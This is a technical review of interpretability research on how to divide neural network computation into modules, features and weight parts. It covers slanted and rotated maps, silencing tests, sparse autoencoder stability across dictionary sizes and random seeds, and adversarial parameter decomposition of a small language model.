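Slanted axes can help when, for example, two neurons store two quantities as h₁ = a + b and h₂ = b. If a and b are both 1, the state is (2, 1). Setting h₂ to zero removes b but changes a, which equals h₁ − h₂, from 1 to 2. Removing a direction leaves b unchanged only if that direction is (1, 0), and leaves a unchanged only if it is (1, 1). These directions meet at 45 degrees, so no rotation avoids the problem, because rotated axes stay perpendicular. The slanted coordinates h₁ − h₂ and h₂ separate a from b exactly, and the map that produces them has a condition number of only about 2.6.

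For recurrent networks, the researchers trained Q together with two linear readouts. One readout had to solve task A from block A alone, and the other had to solve task B from block B alone. This objective requires each block to be sufficient for its own task, but does not require it to be useless for the other task. They tested that separately by silencing each block at every time step on new trials.

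They summarised the result in a *double dissociation index*:

DDI = max( min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0 )

The selective drops Δˢᵉˡ are the losses of accuracy on the task that each silencing should impair, and the collateral drops Δᶜᵒˡ are the losses on the task that it should leave unaffected. Using the smaller selective drop and the larger collateral drop prevents a good result from one silencing from offsetting a poor result from the other.

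In one experiment, tanh networks saw noisy motion and noisy colour together, and a cue told them which of the two to report. With bounded invertible maps, the average accuracies over ten networks were:

| Silenced block | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The selective drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the collateral drops are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Although the scale runs to 1, the index can't exceed about 0.37 if silencing a block reduces the network to guessing, because each question has two possible answers and guessing gets 50% right. The last row shows that the division is incomplete, because the residual block supports both tasks.

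The table compares these networks with the softplus and tanh networks that learned 11 tasks:

| Blocks made from | Softplus, 11 tasks | Tanh, 11 tasks | Tanh, motion and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, sorted by their activity | 0.59 | 0.00 | about 0 |
| Rotated directions | 0.73 | 0.37 | about 0 |
| Slanted directions | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The networks for motion and colour need slanted axes to separate the two tasks, whereas a rotation is enough in the other tanh network. In the 11-task networks, an answer counted as correct if it was within π/5 of the right direction, so a random answer would be correct 20% of the time. The intact networks were correct more than 95% of the time. If silencing made the answers random, the index could be at most a little under 0.8. The tanh network's index was 0.37, about half of that.

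In the softplus column, the index fell from 0.73 for rotated directions to 0.70 for slanted ones. Every rotation is also a bounded invertible map, so the best slanted directions must do at least as well as the best rotated ones. The search therefore did not find the best map. During training, the researchers kept the version of each map that caused the most selective harm, a measure that ignores collateral damage. A low index may mean only that the search missed a better division.

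The same experiments show why silencing is a better test than prediction. An older method finds the single direction along which a network's activity best predicts the strength of the motion, and another for colour. These two nearly perpendicular directions explained 77% and 76% of the variance, but silencing either one lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The network did not depend on these directions for its decisions, even though its activity along them contained the information.

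### Content and style, syntax and meaning

Saha and colleagues also searched for modules in networks that other researchers had trained. These networks had no pair of tasks with scores to compare, so the team used examples that share one property and differ in another. For images, they redrew 800 photographs in each of 800 artistic styles. They then trained Q so that pictures of the same scene were close together in a content block and pictures in the same style were close together in a style block.

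The test used 100 new scenes, each in the same 100 new styles, so each image shared its style with 99 others and its content with a different 99. For each image, the researchers found the 99 nearest neighbours in the style block and in the content block, and counted how many had the same style. The style selectivity ratio is the average count in the style block divided by the average count in the content block. The content ratio instead counts neighbours with the same content, and divides the content block's average by the style block's. A ratio of 1 means that matching neighbours are equally common in both blocks.

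For Swin-Base, an image transformer, the ratios were:

| Class of maps | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotations | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Bounded invertible maps | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Groups of neurons barely separate content from style, while rotated directions separate them well. Most of the other image networks showed the same pattern, except the ResNet family, an older design whose layers apply small filters across the image. In ResNet-50, even the bounded invertible maps gave a ratio of only 1.2 for both properties. Saha and colleagues suggest that these networks may store style in a form that linear maps cannot easily separate.

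For language models, the two properties were meaning and grammatical structure. One block had to match sentences with their paraphrases, and the other had to match sentences that had the same structure but different words. The score is the advantage of the right block over the wrong one, as a share of the right block's accuracy. It is 0 when both blocks do equally well and 1 when the wrong block never finds a match. For the single nearest neighbour, the scores for syntax and meaning were:

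| Model | Permutations | Rotations | Bounded invertible maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.17 and 0.04 | 0.95 and 0.56 | 0.98 and 0.80 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.33 and 0.16 | 0.85 and 0.67 | 0.94 and 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.85 and 0.48 | 0.95 and 0.79 |

The scores for syntax are more impressive than the scores for meaning. Paraphrases often share words with the original sentence, which could help explain the scores for meaning, but sentences with the same structure had very few words in common at matching positions.

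The researchers also checked the blocks against brain scans, which they had not used to train the maps. The style block was better at predicting activity in early visual areas, which respond to textures and other local details, and the content block was better in areas that recognise objects. In the language areas, the meaning block did better than the syntax block, but the whole sentence vector did better than either.

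These results show where a network stores information, which is weaker evidence than the results for recurrent networks. The directions for motion and colour also contained the right information, but removing them made almost no difference. Saha and colleagues propose the missing experiment, which is to remove the content block and check whether the network can no longer recognise objects but can still judge textures.

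### Whether the map creates the division

A map for a layer of 256 neurons has tens of thousands of adjustable numbers, so it might produce a division that fits the training examples but has nothing to do with how the network works. Saha and colleagues ran several controls to check for this.

In the ten networks for motion and colour, each trained map was compared with 100 random maps that had exactly the same stretching factors but different directions. The average index in this comparison was 0.261 for the trained maps and 0.0009 for the random ones. Maps trained with the right answers shuffled had an index of 0.010. For Swin-Base, shuffling the content and style labels left both selectivity ratios close to 1 for all three classes of maps.

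They also tried pairs that should not separate. Reporting the stronger of two stimuli requires the same comparison whether or not a delay separates them, and no bounded invertible map gave an index above 0.052 for those two tasks. For images of handwritten digits, they tried to separate an image's exact content from its category (the digit it showed). The exact content determines the digit, so no content block can exclude the category. The score for content was high, but the score for category was −0.08, compared with 0.57 for style on the same images.

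These controls rule out the simplest worry, that a flexible linear map can separate anything from anything, but they are less informative about how much slant to allow. In tests with blocks of different sizes, some maps had condition numbers of around 10,000. Suppose two neurons store h₁ = a + b and h₂ = 0.0002b. The directions for a and b are only about a hundredth of a degree apart, but a map with a condition number of 10,000 separates them. It recovers b by multiplying h₂ by 5,000, so an error of 0.0002 in h₂ changes the recovered b by 1. Functions separated this way are mathematically distinct, but a little noise in the network would mix them. Saha and colleagues found double dissociations across a wide range of condition numbers, so their overall result does not depend on such extreme maps.

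A more basic limit is that the analyst chooses the two functions before the search begins. For example, a network might have two hidden coordinates, x and y, and four tasks. Task A uses x, task B uses y, task C uses x + y and task D uses x − y. An analyst who asks about A and B will find a perfect division into x and y, and one who asks about C and D will find an equally perfect division into x + y and x − y. Both divisions would pass every control, because both pairs of functions are separable. But silencing x harms both C and D, and silencing x + y harms both A and B, so neither division works for all four tasks. A successful search shows that a division exists for the chosen pair of functions, but it doesn't show that the network has only one division.

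### Looking for modules without naming the functions

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to choose the basis from the network alone. Their *Interaction Basis* uses two matrices for each layer. G records how the layer's activations vary together over the data. M records how strongly changes along each direction affect the network's final outputs, and which directions affect them in similar ways. The method looks for coordinates in which both matrices are diagonal:

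1. Rescale the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and drop any direction that never varies. G becomes the identity matrix.
2. Rotate to the eigenvectors of M. This makes M diagonal and leaves G unchanged.
3. Drop any direction that has no effect on the output, and scale the others by their effect.

We can try this method on the earlier network, which computes y₁ = 2x₁ and y₂ = 3x₂ but stores the scaled sum and difference of its inputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, G is already the identity. M is [[6.5, −2.5], [−2.5, 6.5]], with eigenvalues 4 and 9, and its eigenvectors are the directions along which x₁ and x₂ vary. The method therefore recovers the two separate paths without anyone having to specify what they are for.

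Any invertible linear change of the starting coordinates also leads to the same basis, apart from the signs of the axes. After the first step, any two sets of starting coordinates differ only by a rotation, and the eigenvectors of M rotate with them. As with other methods based on eigenvectors, the basis is not unique when two eigenvalues are equal.

The same work proposes a way to divide the resulting graph into modules. A network's weights can usually change in many ways without affecting its outputs. If two modules do not interact, the weights in each can change in these ways regardless of the other, which gives the network more freedom. Each link between the modules can remove some of that freedom. Because training tends to favour solutions with more of it, Bushnaq and colleagues expect training to favour modular networks, other things being equal. They accept that training could still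 favour non-modular solutions if there are many more of them.

The argument implies that links should be combined by adding the logarithms of their strengths, measured relative to a cutoff below which a link is too weak to matter. If the cutoff is 0.01, two links of strength 0.1 are each 10 times the cutoff, so together they count as much as one link 10 × 10 = 100 times the cutoff, which has a strength of 1. An ordinary sum would count them as one link of strength 0.2. The best division has the smallest total of these logarithms for the links between modules. The argument treats the links as independent, and Bushnaq and colleagues offer it as a rough guide.

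Tests of the *Local Interaction Basis*, a version that needs less computation and measures effects on the next layer, gave mixed results. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping back to 0 after 112. Networks trained on this task are known to represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so the researchers hoped to find one module for each frequency. In their clearest example, the modules mostly separated the three main frequencies, but only after the researchers lowered the resolution parameter of the Q score from 1 to 0.5. The modules in the other networks were less clear, and the researchers concluded that module detection "works sometimes but not reliably".

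In a small image classifier, the method found one direction in each layer that distinguished animals from vehicles, whereas principal components spread this distinction over several directions. Replacing each image's value along the direction with the average for its true group, animal or vehicle, raised the classifier's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This shows that the network uses the direction to tell the two groups apart, but a direction the network uses need not be a module.

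The Local Interaction Basis found no modules in GPT-2 small or in a much smaller language model. Saha and colleagues did separate syntax from meaning in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, but they were looking for something different. They asked whether one layer stores two named properties in separate places, while the Local Interaction Basis has to find parts that stay mostly separate from layer to layer, without knowing what any of them does. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that it failed because it allows no more features than a layer has dimensions. This suspicion has also encouraged researchers to try decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations.

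### When any network matches any algorithm

All the maps so far are linear. An analyst might want to allow curved ones too, because a network may not store its variables along straight lines. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues studied what happens when the maps are unrestricted in *causal abstraction*, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The analyst chooses a map from the network's hidden states to the algorithm's variables, then takes the value of one variable from a run on one input, inserts it into a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

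They proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can pass this test for any algorithm. Among other things, the proof assumes that every layer has a different hidden state for every input, and that for every possible output, each layer has a hidden state that leads to it. The map can then work like a lookup table, assigning each hidden state whatever values the algorithm requires. After a swap, it picks a hidden state that leads to the required output.

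In the two-bit example, suppose a network computes *a* XOR *b* and its hidden layer has a different state for each of the four inputs. One algorithm stores *a* in the hidden layer and combines it with *b* afterwards. Another computes *c* = *a* XOR *b* straight away and then outputs it.

To test the algorithm that stores a, we label the hidden states by (a, b). We run the network on 00 and replace a with its value from a run on 10. The new label is (1, 0), which belongs to the hidden state for the input 10, and the network outputs 1 as predicted. To test the algorithm that computes c, we label the same states by (c, a). The run on 00 has the label (0, 0), and changing c to 1 gives (1, 0), which now labels the state for the input 01. The network again outputs 1 as predicted. Both algorithms pass every such test, even though the hidden layer has already solved the problem in the second algorithm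 but not in the first.

There are only 24 ways to label the states here. A real layer has a continuous range of states, including many that no input produces, and an unrestricted map can use all of them. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. The untrained models could not complete these sentences, but the maps reached 100% accuracy on the swapping test for an algorithm that completes them correctly, so the test was measuring what the maps had learned.

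The problem also occurs in small networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, also from 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on Boolean functions such as XOR and listed all the candidate explanations. Several circuits (subsets of the network's parts) could reproduce the network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from algorithms instead, several algorithms could match one network, and one algorithm could match several subspaces.

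Even a function as simple as XOR can be computed by many algorithms. An algorithm might compute two intermediate bits from the inputs a and b, then combine them. There are 256 possible pairs of intermediate bits, and 84 of them keep enough information to give the right answer. If we ignore the order of the bits and whether 0 and 1 are swapped in either one, 11 pairs remain. They include a with b, a AND b with a OR b, and the XOR of a and b with a constant bit. All these algorithms give identical outputs, so we can distinguish them only by evidence from inside the network, and that evidence depends on the maps we allow.

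### How much flexibility to allow

Allowing more maps makes a success easier to achieve and therefore less informative. A failure becomes more informative, provided that the search was thorough. For a layer of 256 neurons, the classes compare as follows:

| Allowed maps | Adjustable numbers | What a successful silencing or swapping test shows |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations | none, only a choice of order | separate groups of neurons support the two functions |
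| Rotations | 32,640 | perpendicular subspaces support them |
| Bounded invertible maps | up to 65,536 | slanted subspaces support them, possibly very close together |
| Unrestricted nonlinear maps | no limit | the layer keeps different inputs apart |

An analyst can recover some of the lost information by reporting the smallest class of maps that works. "The tanh network separates these tasks after a rotation" is a stronger claim than "some linear map separates them", and it also implies that groups of neurons did not separate them. Controls also help, because they measure how well the same search does when there is nothing to find. Saha and colleagues used shuffled labels and random maps as controls, and Sutter and colleagues' result suggests adding untrained networks. If a map separates content from style equally well in an untrained network, the separation may already exist in the pixels.

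The network's architecture gives some reason to consider only linear maps. The next layer receives its input through a weight matrix, so it can pick out a linear subspace in one step. Extracting a variable with a curved map may take several layers of computation, which the network may never carry out. This argument does not favour rotations over slanted maps, since a weight matrix can use slanted directions just as easily. The limit on the condition number must be based on something else, such as the amount of noise in the network's activations.

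## When there are more features than dimensions

Like any basis, the Local Interaction Basis has no more directions than the layer has dimensions. A network can store more features than that, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the language of a sentence. It does this through *superposition*, which stores features along directions that are not at right angles. If a layer with 768 dimensions stores 5,000 features, no basis, rotated or slanted, has a separate axis for each of them.

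### Five features in a plane

Suppose two neurons store five features, each either on or off, in evenly spaced directions at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for other pairs.

The state of the two neurons is the sum of the directions of the features that are on. The next layer reads a feature by taking the inner product of the state with that feature's direction, and classifies the feature as on if the result is above 0.4.

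| Features on | Readings for features 1 to 5 | Features reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1 and 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 2 |

The last row shows an error. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, so when those two are on, the next layer detects only feature 2, which is off.

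The readings are right for 16 of the 32 possible combinations. If each feature is on half the time, independently of the others, the next layer is wrong half the time. If each is on only 5% of the time, the next layer is wrong about 1.1% of the time, because the combinations it misreads seldom occur. Superposition therefore works when each feature is rarely on.

Having more features than dimensions also makes silencing less precise. If we remove everything along the direction of feature 1, feature 3 shrinks from length 1 to 0.59 and feature 2 to 0.95, and both point the same way. We cannot silence one of the five features without damaging the others, so a test for double dissociation between single features would fail even though the network can distinguish them.

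### How a sparse autoencoder picks its directions

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance. The usual tool for finding them is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds a layer's activation vector x from a few items on a long list. It computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)  and  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

where f holds one strength for each item and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. Each column of W_dec is a direction, called an *element* here, and the columns together form the *dictionary*. In the simplest version, training minimises

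‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises the use of many elements. A common variant, TopK, has no second term and instead keeps only the k largest strengths for each input.

An analyst has to choose the number of elements and the value of λ or k, and training starts from random weights. If the dictionary is privileged, it should not depend much on these choices or on the starting weights. Data can determine a dictionary when the codes are sparse enough and the examples varied enough. Nobody knows whether a language model's activations meet those conditions, or whether training finds the right dictionary if they do.

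### Larger dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, each with between 768 and 98,304 elements, and moved elements from larger autoencoders into smaller ones.

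Some elements of the larger dictionary had no close counterpart in the smaller one (no cosine of 0.7 or more). Adding one of these to the smaller dictionary usually made it more accurate, because the element supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Adding an element that did have a close counterpart usually made it less accurate, because both elements then contributed the same information. The researchers could fix this by replacing the related elements in the smaller dictionary with those from the larger one, instead of adding to them.

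A smaller dictionary is therefore incomplete, but a large enough one might not be. The results on atomicity are harder to reconcile with a canonical set. Earlier work had found that elements split as dictionaries grow. For example, an element for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became separate elements for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. If elements only split, each dictionary would be a finer version of the last. But Leask and colleagues also found elements in larger dictionaries that each resembled several elements of a smaller one.

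They illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary can have six elements, one for each of three colours and three shapes, and two of them are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine elements, one for each combination, so that only one is active. The penalty is lower for the larger dictionary. In the earlier example of sparse codes in a plane, the point (2, 2) could be written as 2e₁ + 2e₂ or as 2.83s. The strengths add up to 4 in the first description and 2.83 in the second, so training will create the diagonal element s if there is room for it, even when the two original properties vary independently.

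To break up such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. An element for Einstein separated into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others, and the pieces resembled elements of smaller dictionaries. But the second autoencoder has its own size and penalty, so we have no more reason to think its pieces are atomic. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

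### Different random seeds

Analysts choose a dictionary's size for a reason, but they have no reason to prefer one set of random starting weights, or *seed*, to another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders of 32,768 elements on the same layer of Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed.

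The elements of a dictionary come in no particular order, so the researchers paired them to maximize the average cosine, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's. They counted an element as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

Only 42% of the elements were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 elements, 30% were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of the elements in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active elements reduced it.

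Some unshared elements are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and an automatically written description of it predicted its activity well. The element matched to it in the other dictionary, with a cosine of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. Anyone who had trained only the second dictionary would have had no evidence of the first element. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide a layer's activations rather than a list of the features the network really uses.

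Low overlap has at least two possible explanations. Several dictionaries might fit the activations equally well, or there might be a single best one that training fails to reach. Paulo and Belrose point to the many local optima of the training objective, which could occur in either case.

### Shared subspaces under unshared elements

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the elements that fail to recur. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 elements, and recorded how often each element of one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. They found that 52% of the elements were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. The average element reappeared about three-quarters of the time. That average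 is well above 42%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because this study compared only the decoder directions and used a different model and a smaller dictionary.

Removing stable elements also damaged the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly adjusts for unstable elements being active less often. Descriptions of unstable elements mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones, while stable elements more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles.

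The unstable elements differed from seed to seed but lay in similar subspaces. The main directions that summarised the unstable elements of one dictionary also summarised those of another fairly accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that training with different seeds often produces different axes for the same region. But the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, and two unrelated subspaces of that size would also overlap a good deal.

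In a test on artificial data, they created 100 features in 32 dimensions and switched on eight at a time. Eighty of the features had random directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds found the 80 almost every time. They found the directions in the plane only about a quarter of the time, although they recovered some of the plane's structure. As in the example with five features, different combinations of directions in a plane can add up to the same point, so the plane is identifiable to some extent but the directions inside it are not.

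The type of autoencoder makes a large difference, as these results for the same layer and dictionary size show:

| Type | Elements active per input | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each element. In this table, the more accurate types are less stable. Longer training did not remove the instability in TopK, where the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

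Researchers have proposed many ways to make dictionaries agree. Gerasimov and colleagues list methods that tie elements to typical points in the data, sort them by how often they should be active, or order them so that the first few rebuild the activations as well as possible. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) restrains the autoencoder's weights instead. Gerasimov and colleagues' own method pools the elements of several dictionaries, removes duplicates, keeps those most likely to reappear and briefly trains the result again. The final dictionary was much more stable than an ordinary one and almost as accurate. However, the extra training made some elements less typical again, which suggests that unstable directions have some use.

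A method can give more stable results without finding a better division. For example, an analyst could get perfect agreement between runs by using the same random seed every time. If a method breaks ties with an added rule, the agreement depends on that rule, and we need a separate reason to think the rule reflects something in the network.

As a control, the team trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable share fell sharply, but many elements still scored as easy to interpret on an automated test. Stability therefore depends on something the model learned, and a convincing description of an element is weaker evidence of such learning.

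### Dividing the weights instead

A dictionary describes what a layer contains but not how the network computes it. *Parameter decomposition* instead divides up the weights that the network uses to compute. Each part is usually a *rank-one* matrix uvᵀ, which takes the component of its input along one direction, v, and produces output along another, u.

Rank-one parts can outnumber dimensions too. Suppose five inputs, one for each feature, feed the two neurons of the earlier example. The weight matrix has two rows and five columns, and the columns are the five directions f₁ to f₅. We can write it as

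W = f₁e₁ᵀ + f₂e₂ᵀ + f₃e₃ᵀ + f₄e₄ᵀ + f₅e₅ᵀ

where eᵢ picks out input i. When only input 1 is on, the other four parts read zero, so we can remove any of them without changing anything. The singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one parts, gives only two parts here. Any two perpendicular axes of the plane will do for them, as with the circle, and most inputs need both.

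The weights that read the features back out divide less neatly into one part per feature. When feature 1 is on, the parts for features 2 and 5 each give a reading of 0.31. But readings below 0.4 do not affect the next layer's output, so removing those two parts leaves that output the same. A part can therefore respond to an input without being needed for it.

Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. It used gradients to estimate which parts mattered for each input, kept the k parts ranked highest and trained them to reproduce the network's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three faults in the method: each part was as large as the whole network, gradient-based estimates of importance can be wrong, and the method found the right parts only when the researchers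 chose k and other settings within a narrow range.

Their replacement uses rank-one parts and defines importance by removal. An additional small network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each part on each input. A part with importance 1 must stay at full strength, and a part with importance 0 can have any strength. During training, the method multiplies each part by a random number m between g and 1, giving the weights

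W′ = Σ m uvᵀ

and requires the altered network to produce the original output. A penalty on g pushes the importances down, so that a part keeps a high importance only if the network needs it.

They tested the method on toy models with known mechanisms, including one with features in superposition and others that spread a computation over several layers. It recovered the mechanisms in every model, including two that the first method could hardly decompose. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended the method to a two-layer transformer that had to find an earlier copy of a token and repeat the token that followed it. They recovered the expected two-step circuit. Five of the six attention matrices had a single part each, and the sixth, which has to carry the identity of the repeated token, had 11. They caution that it is hard to establish the true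 mechanism even in a toy transformer, because most of their evidence came from removing parts.

### The four requirements and the adversarial step

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a third version, *adversarial parameter decomposition*, to a complete language model. It has four requirements:

1. The parts add up to the original weights.
2. Each input needs as few parts as possible.
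3. We can remove the parts that an input doesn't need, in any combination and by any amount, without changing the output.
4. Each part is as simple as possible.

The third requirement is much stricter than requiring the output to stay the same when all the unneeded parts are removed at once. If two parts add +3 and −3 to the same output, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 3, so under this requirement both parts count as needed.

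Without this requirement, a decomposition could be a lookup table. An analyst could invent one part for each training example, each able to produce the right output for its example on its own, then add one more part to make the total equal the original weights. Every input would need only one part, but the parts would be unrelated to how the network works. This fails once the unneeded parts can stay partly switched on, because they interfere with the needed one.

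Testing every combination is impossible, and random sampling can miss the harmful ones. Suppose the output changes only if ten particular parts all lose more than half their strength. When each strength is a random number between 0 and 1, this happens about once in 1,000 trials. The adversarial step searches for such cases by repeatedly adjusting the strengths of the unneeded parts in the direction that damages the output most. Training then changes the decomposition so that these adjustments do less damage. Training also continues to use random removals.

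Simplicity needs more than the rank-one form. Two parts that read different inputs but write along the same direction add up to

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

which is also rank one, so a single part could do two unrelated jobs. The researchers noticed signs of this and added a penalty that rises slightly faster than the number of inputs that need a part. If a part is fully needed on 200 inputs, the penalty is 200 × log₂ 201, or about 1,530. Two parts needed on 100 inputs each cost about 1,332 in total, so separating the jobs is cheaper.

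### A language model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues divided the four-layer model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one parts, leaving out the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors. About 10,000 parts ended up with more than negligible average importance, and processing a typical token required 205 of them.

The reconstruction check compared the prediction error of the original model with that of several altered versions. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it first reached the same error as each altered version.

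| Version of the model | Prediction error | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Late training improves a model only slightly, so a small gap between the errors can represent a large share of the training. The selected parts explain the model's broad behaviour but miss much of its later refinement. When each method used its usual training objective, the decomposition still lost less accuracy than *transcoders*, which replace a layer's computation with a sparse dictionary. This advantage disappeared with matched objectives, although the transcoders failed badly under conditions that differed from their training.

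The decomposition failed the third requirement under a longer adversarial search. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is zero when they are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts are therefore essential. The researchers think they could make the decomposition considerably more robust, but they don't want complete robustness, because small interference from many unused parts can add up in a few very unusual combinations. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

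The results on splitting are better. The team repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many parts available. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 parts were active at least once per million tokens, whereas the number of active transcoder elements grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. One reason is the strict removal rule. If several narrow parts replaced one general part, those that an input did not need would still be partly switched on, and the total output would be too large.

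A second check is less convincing. When the team compared a small transcoder with one eight times the size, 57% of the elements in the small one had more than one match in the large one (a cosine above 0.5). The figure for weight parts was 2.7%. But a part with no match also counts as not having split, and parts from different decompositions generally had low similarity, so a constant number of parts doesn't show that the parts are the same.

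The comparison between seeds addresses that directly. For each direction in one decomposition, the researchers found the most similar direction in another and averaged the cosines:

| What they compared | Average best cosine |
|---|---|
| Weight parts, writing directions | 0.48 |
| Weight parts, reading directions | 0.52 |
| Weight parts before training | 0.13 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on final output | 0.44 |
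| Per-layer transcoder, usual training | 0.81 |

Across seeds, the weight parts agree far more than untrained ones do, but far less than ordinary transcoders, whose features split at larger sizes. For whole rank-one parts the score was only 0.28. That score is bound to be lower, because the cosine between two such parts is the product of the cosines for reading and writing. Stability across sizes is separate from stability across seeds, and neither method does best on both.

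Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these figures. Neural networks may learn well partly because many different solutions work, and for the same reason there could be "an entire space of optimal parameter components" that all describe the network faithfully. If so, the four requirements would narrow the choice of components but not determine it. The low scores could also come from imperfect training, as with sparse autoencoders.

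The team also edited one part by hand. It was active almost only on the first character of emoticons, and changing the direction in which it writes made the model complete them as surprised faces. This kind of separate control could make a division privileged. But an ordinary fine-tuning method with 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked a favourable case.

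### Planted mechanisms and real ones

We have no list of a language model's correct parts, so researchers often judge a decomposition by whether people or other models can interpret it. In the usual *intruder test*, researchers give a language model several inputs that activate a part and one that doesn't, and ask it to find the odd one out. Adversarial parameter decomposition scored about as well as ordinary transcoders on this test once researchers ignored importances below 0.1. But sparse autoencoders can also yield convincing descriptions for a network with random weights, so a good score doesn't prove that the network computes using those parts.

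Recovering a planted mechanism is a stronger test, because the researchers know the answer in advance and the method can fail. The first version of parameter decomposition did fail on the harder toy models, and TopK autoencoders failed on the features that shared a plane. Success shows that a method can find the right parts when a network has parts of the expected kind, but not that a language model has any. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

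Results on larger models also depend on how researchers resolve the ambiguity. A weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use the activations to choose among them. In their method, each part switches on together with one element of a sparse code for the activations, and the active parts must reproduce the matrix's output. They leave out the requirements that the parts add up to the weights and withstand removal in any combination, because these had mixed or harmful effects.

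On one matrix from Gemma-2-2B, Cao and colleagues' parts scored 0.62 on the intruder test, while adversarial parameter decomposition scored 0.20, the score expected from guessing. Cao and colleagues ran this rival method themselves, on a much larger model than its developers had decomposed, so better settings might improve its score. Their own parts may be easier to interpret partly because they come from a sparse code. If so, they could also depend, as the code does, on dictionary size and seed.

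The choice of data also matters, because whether a part is needed depends on the input. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) therefore looks only for the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs, which requires much less computation. Two analysts who choose different inputs may then have good reasons to report different parts of the same weights.

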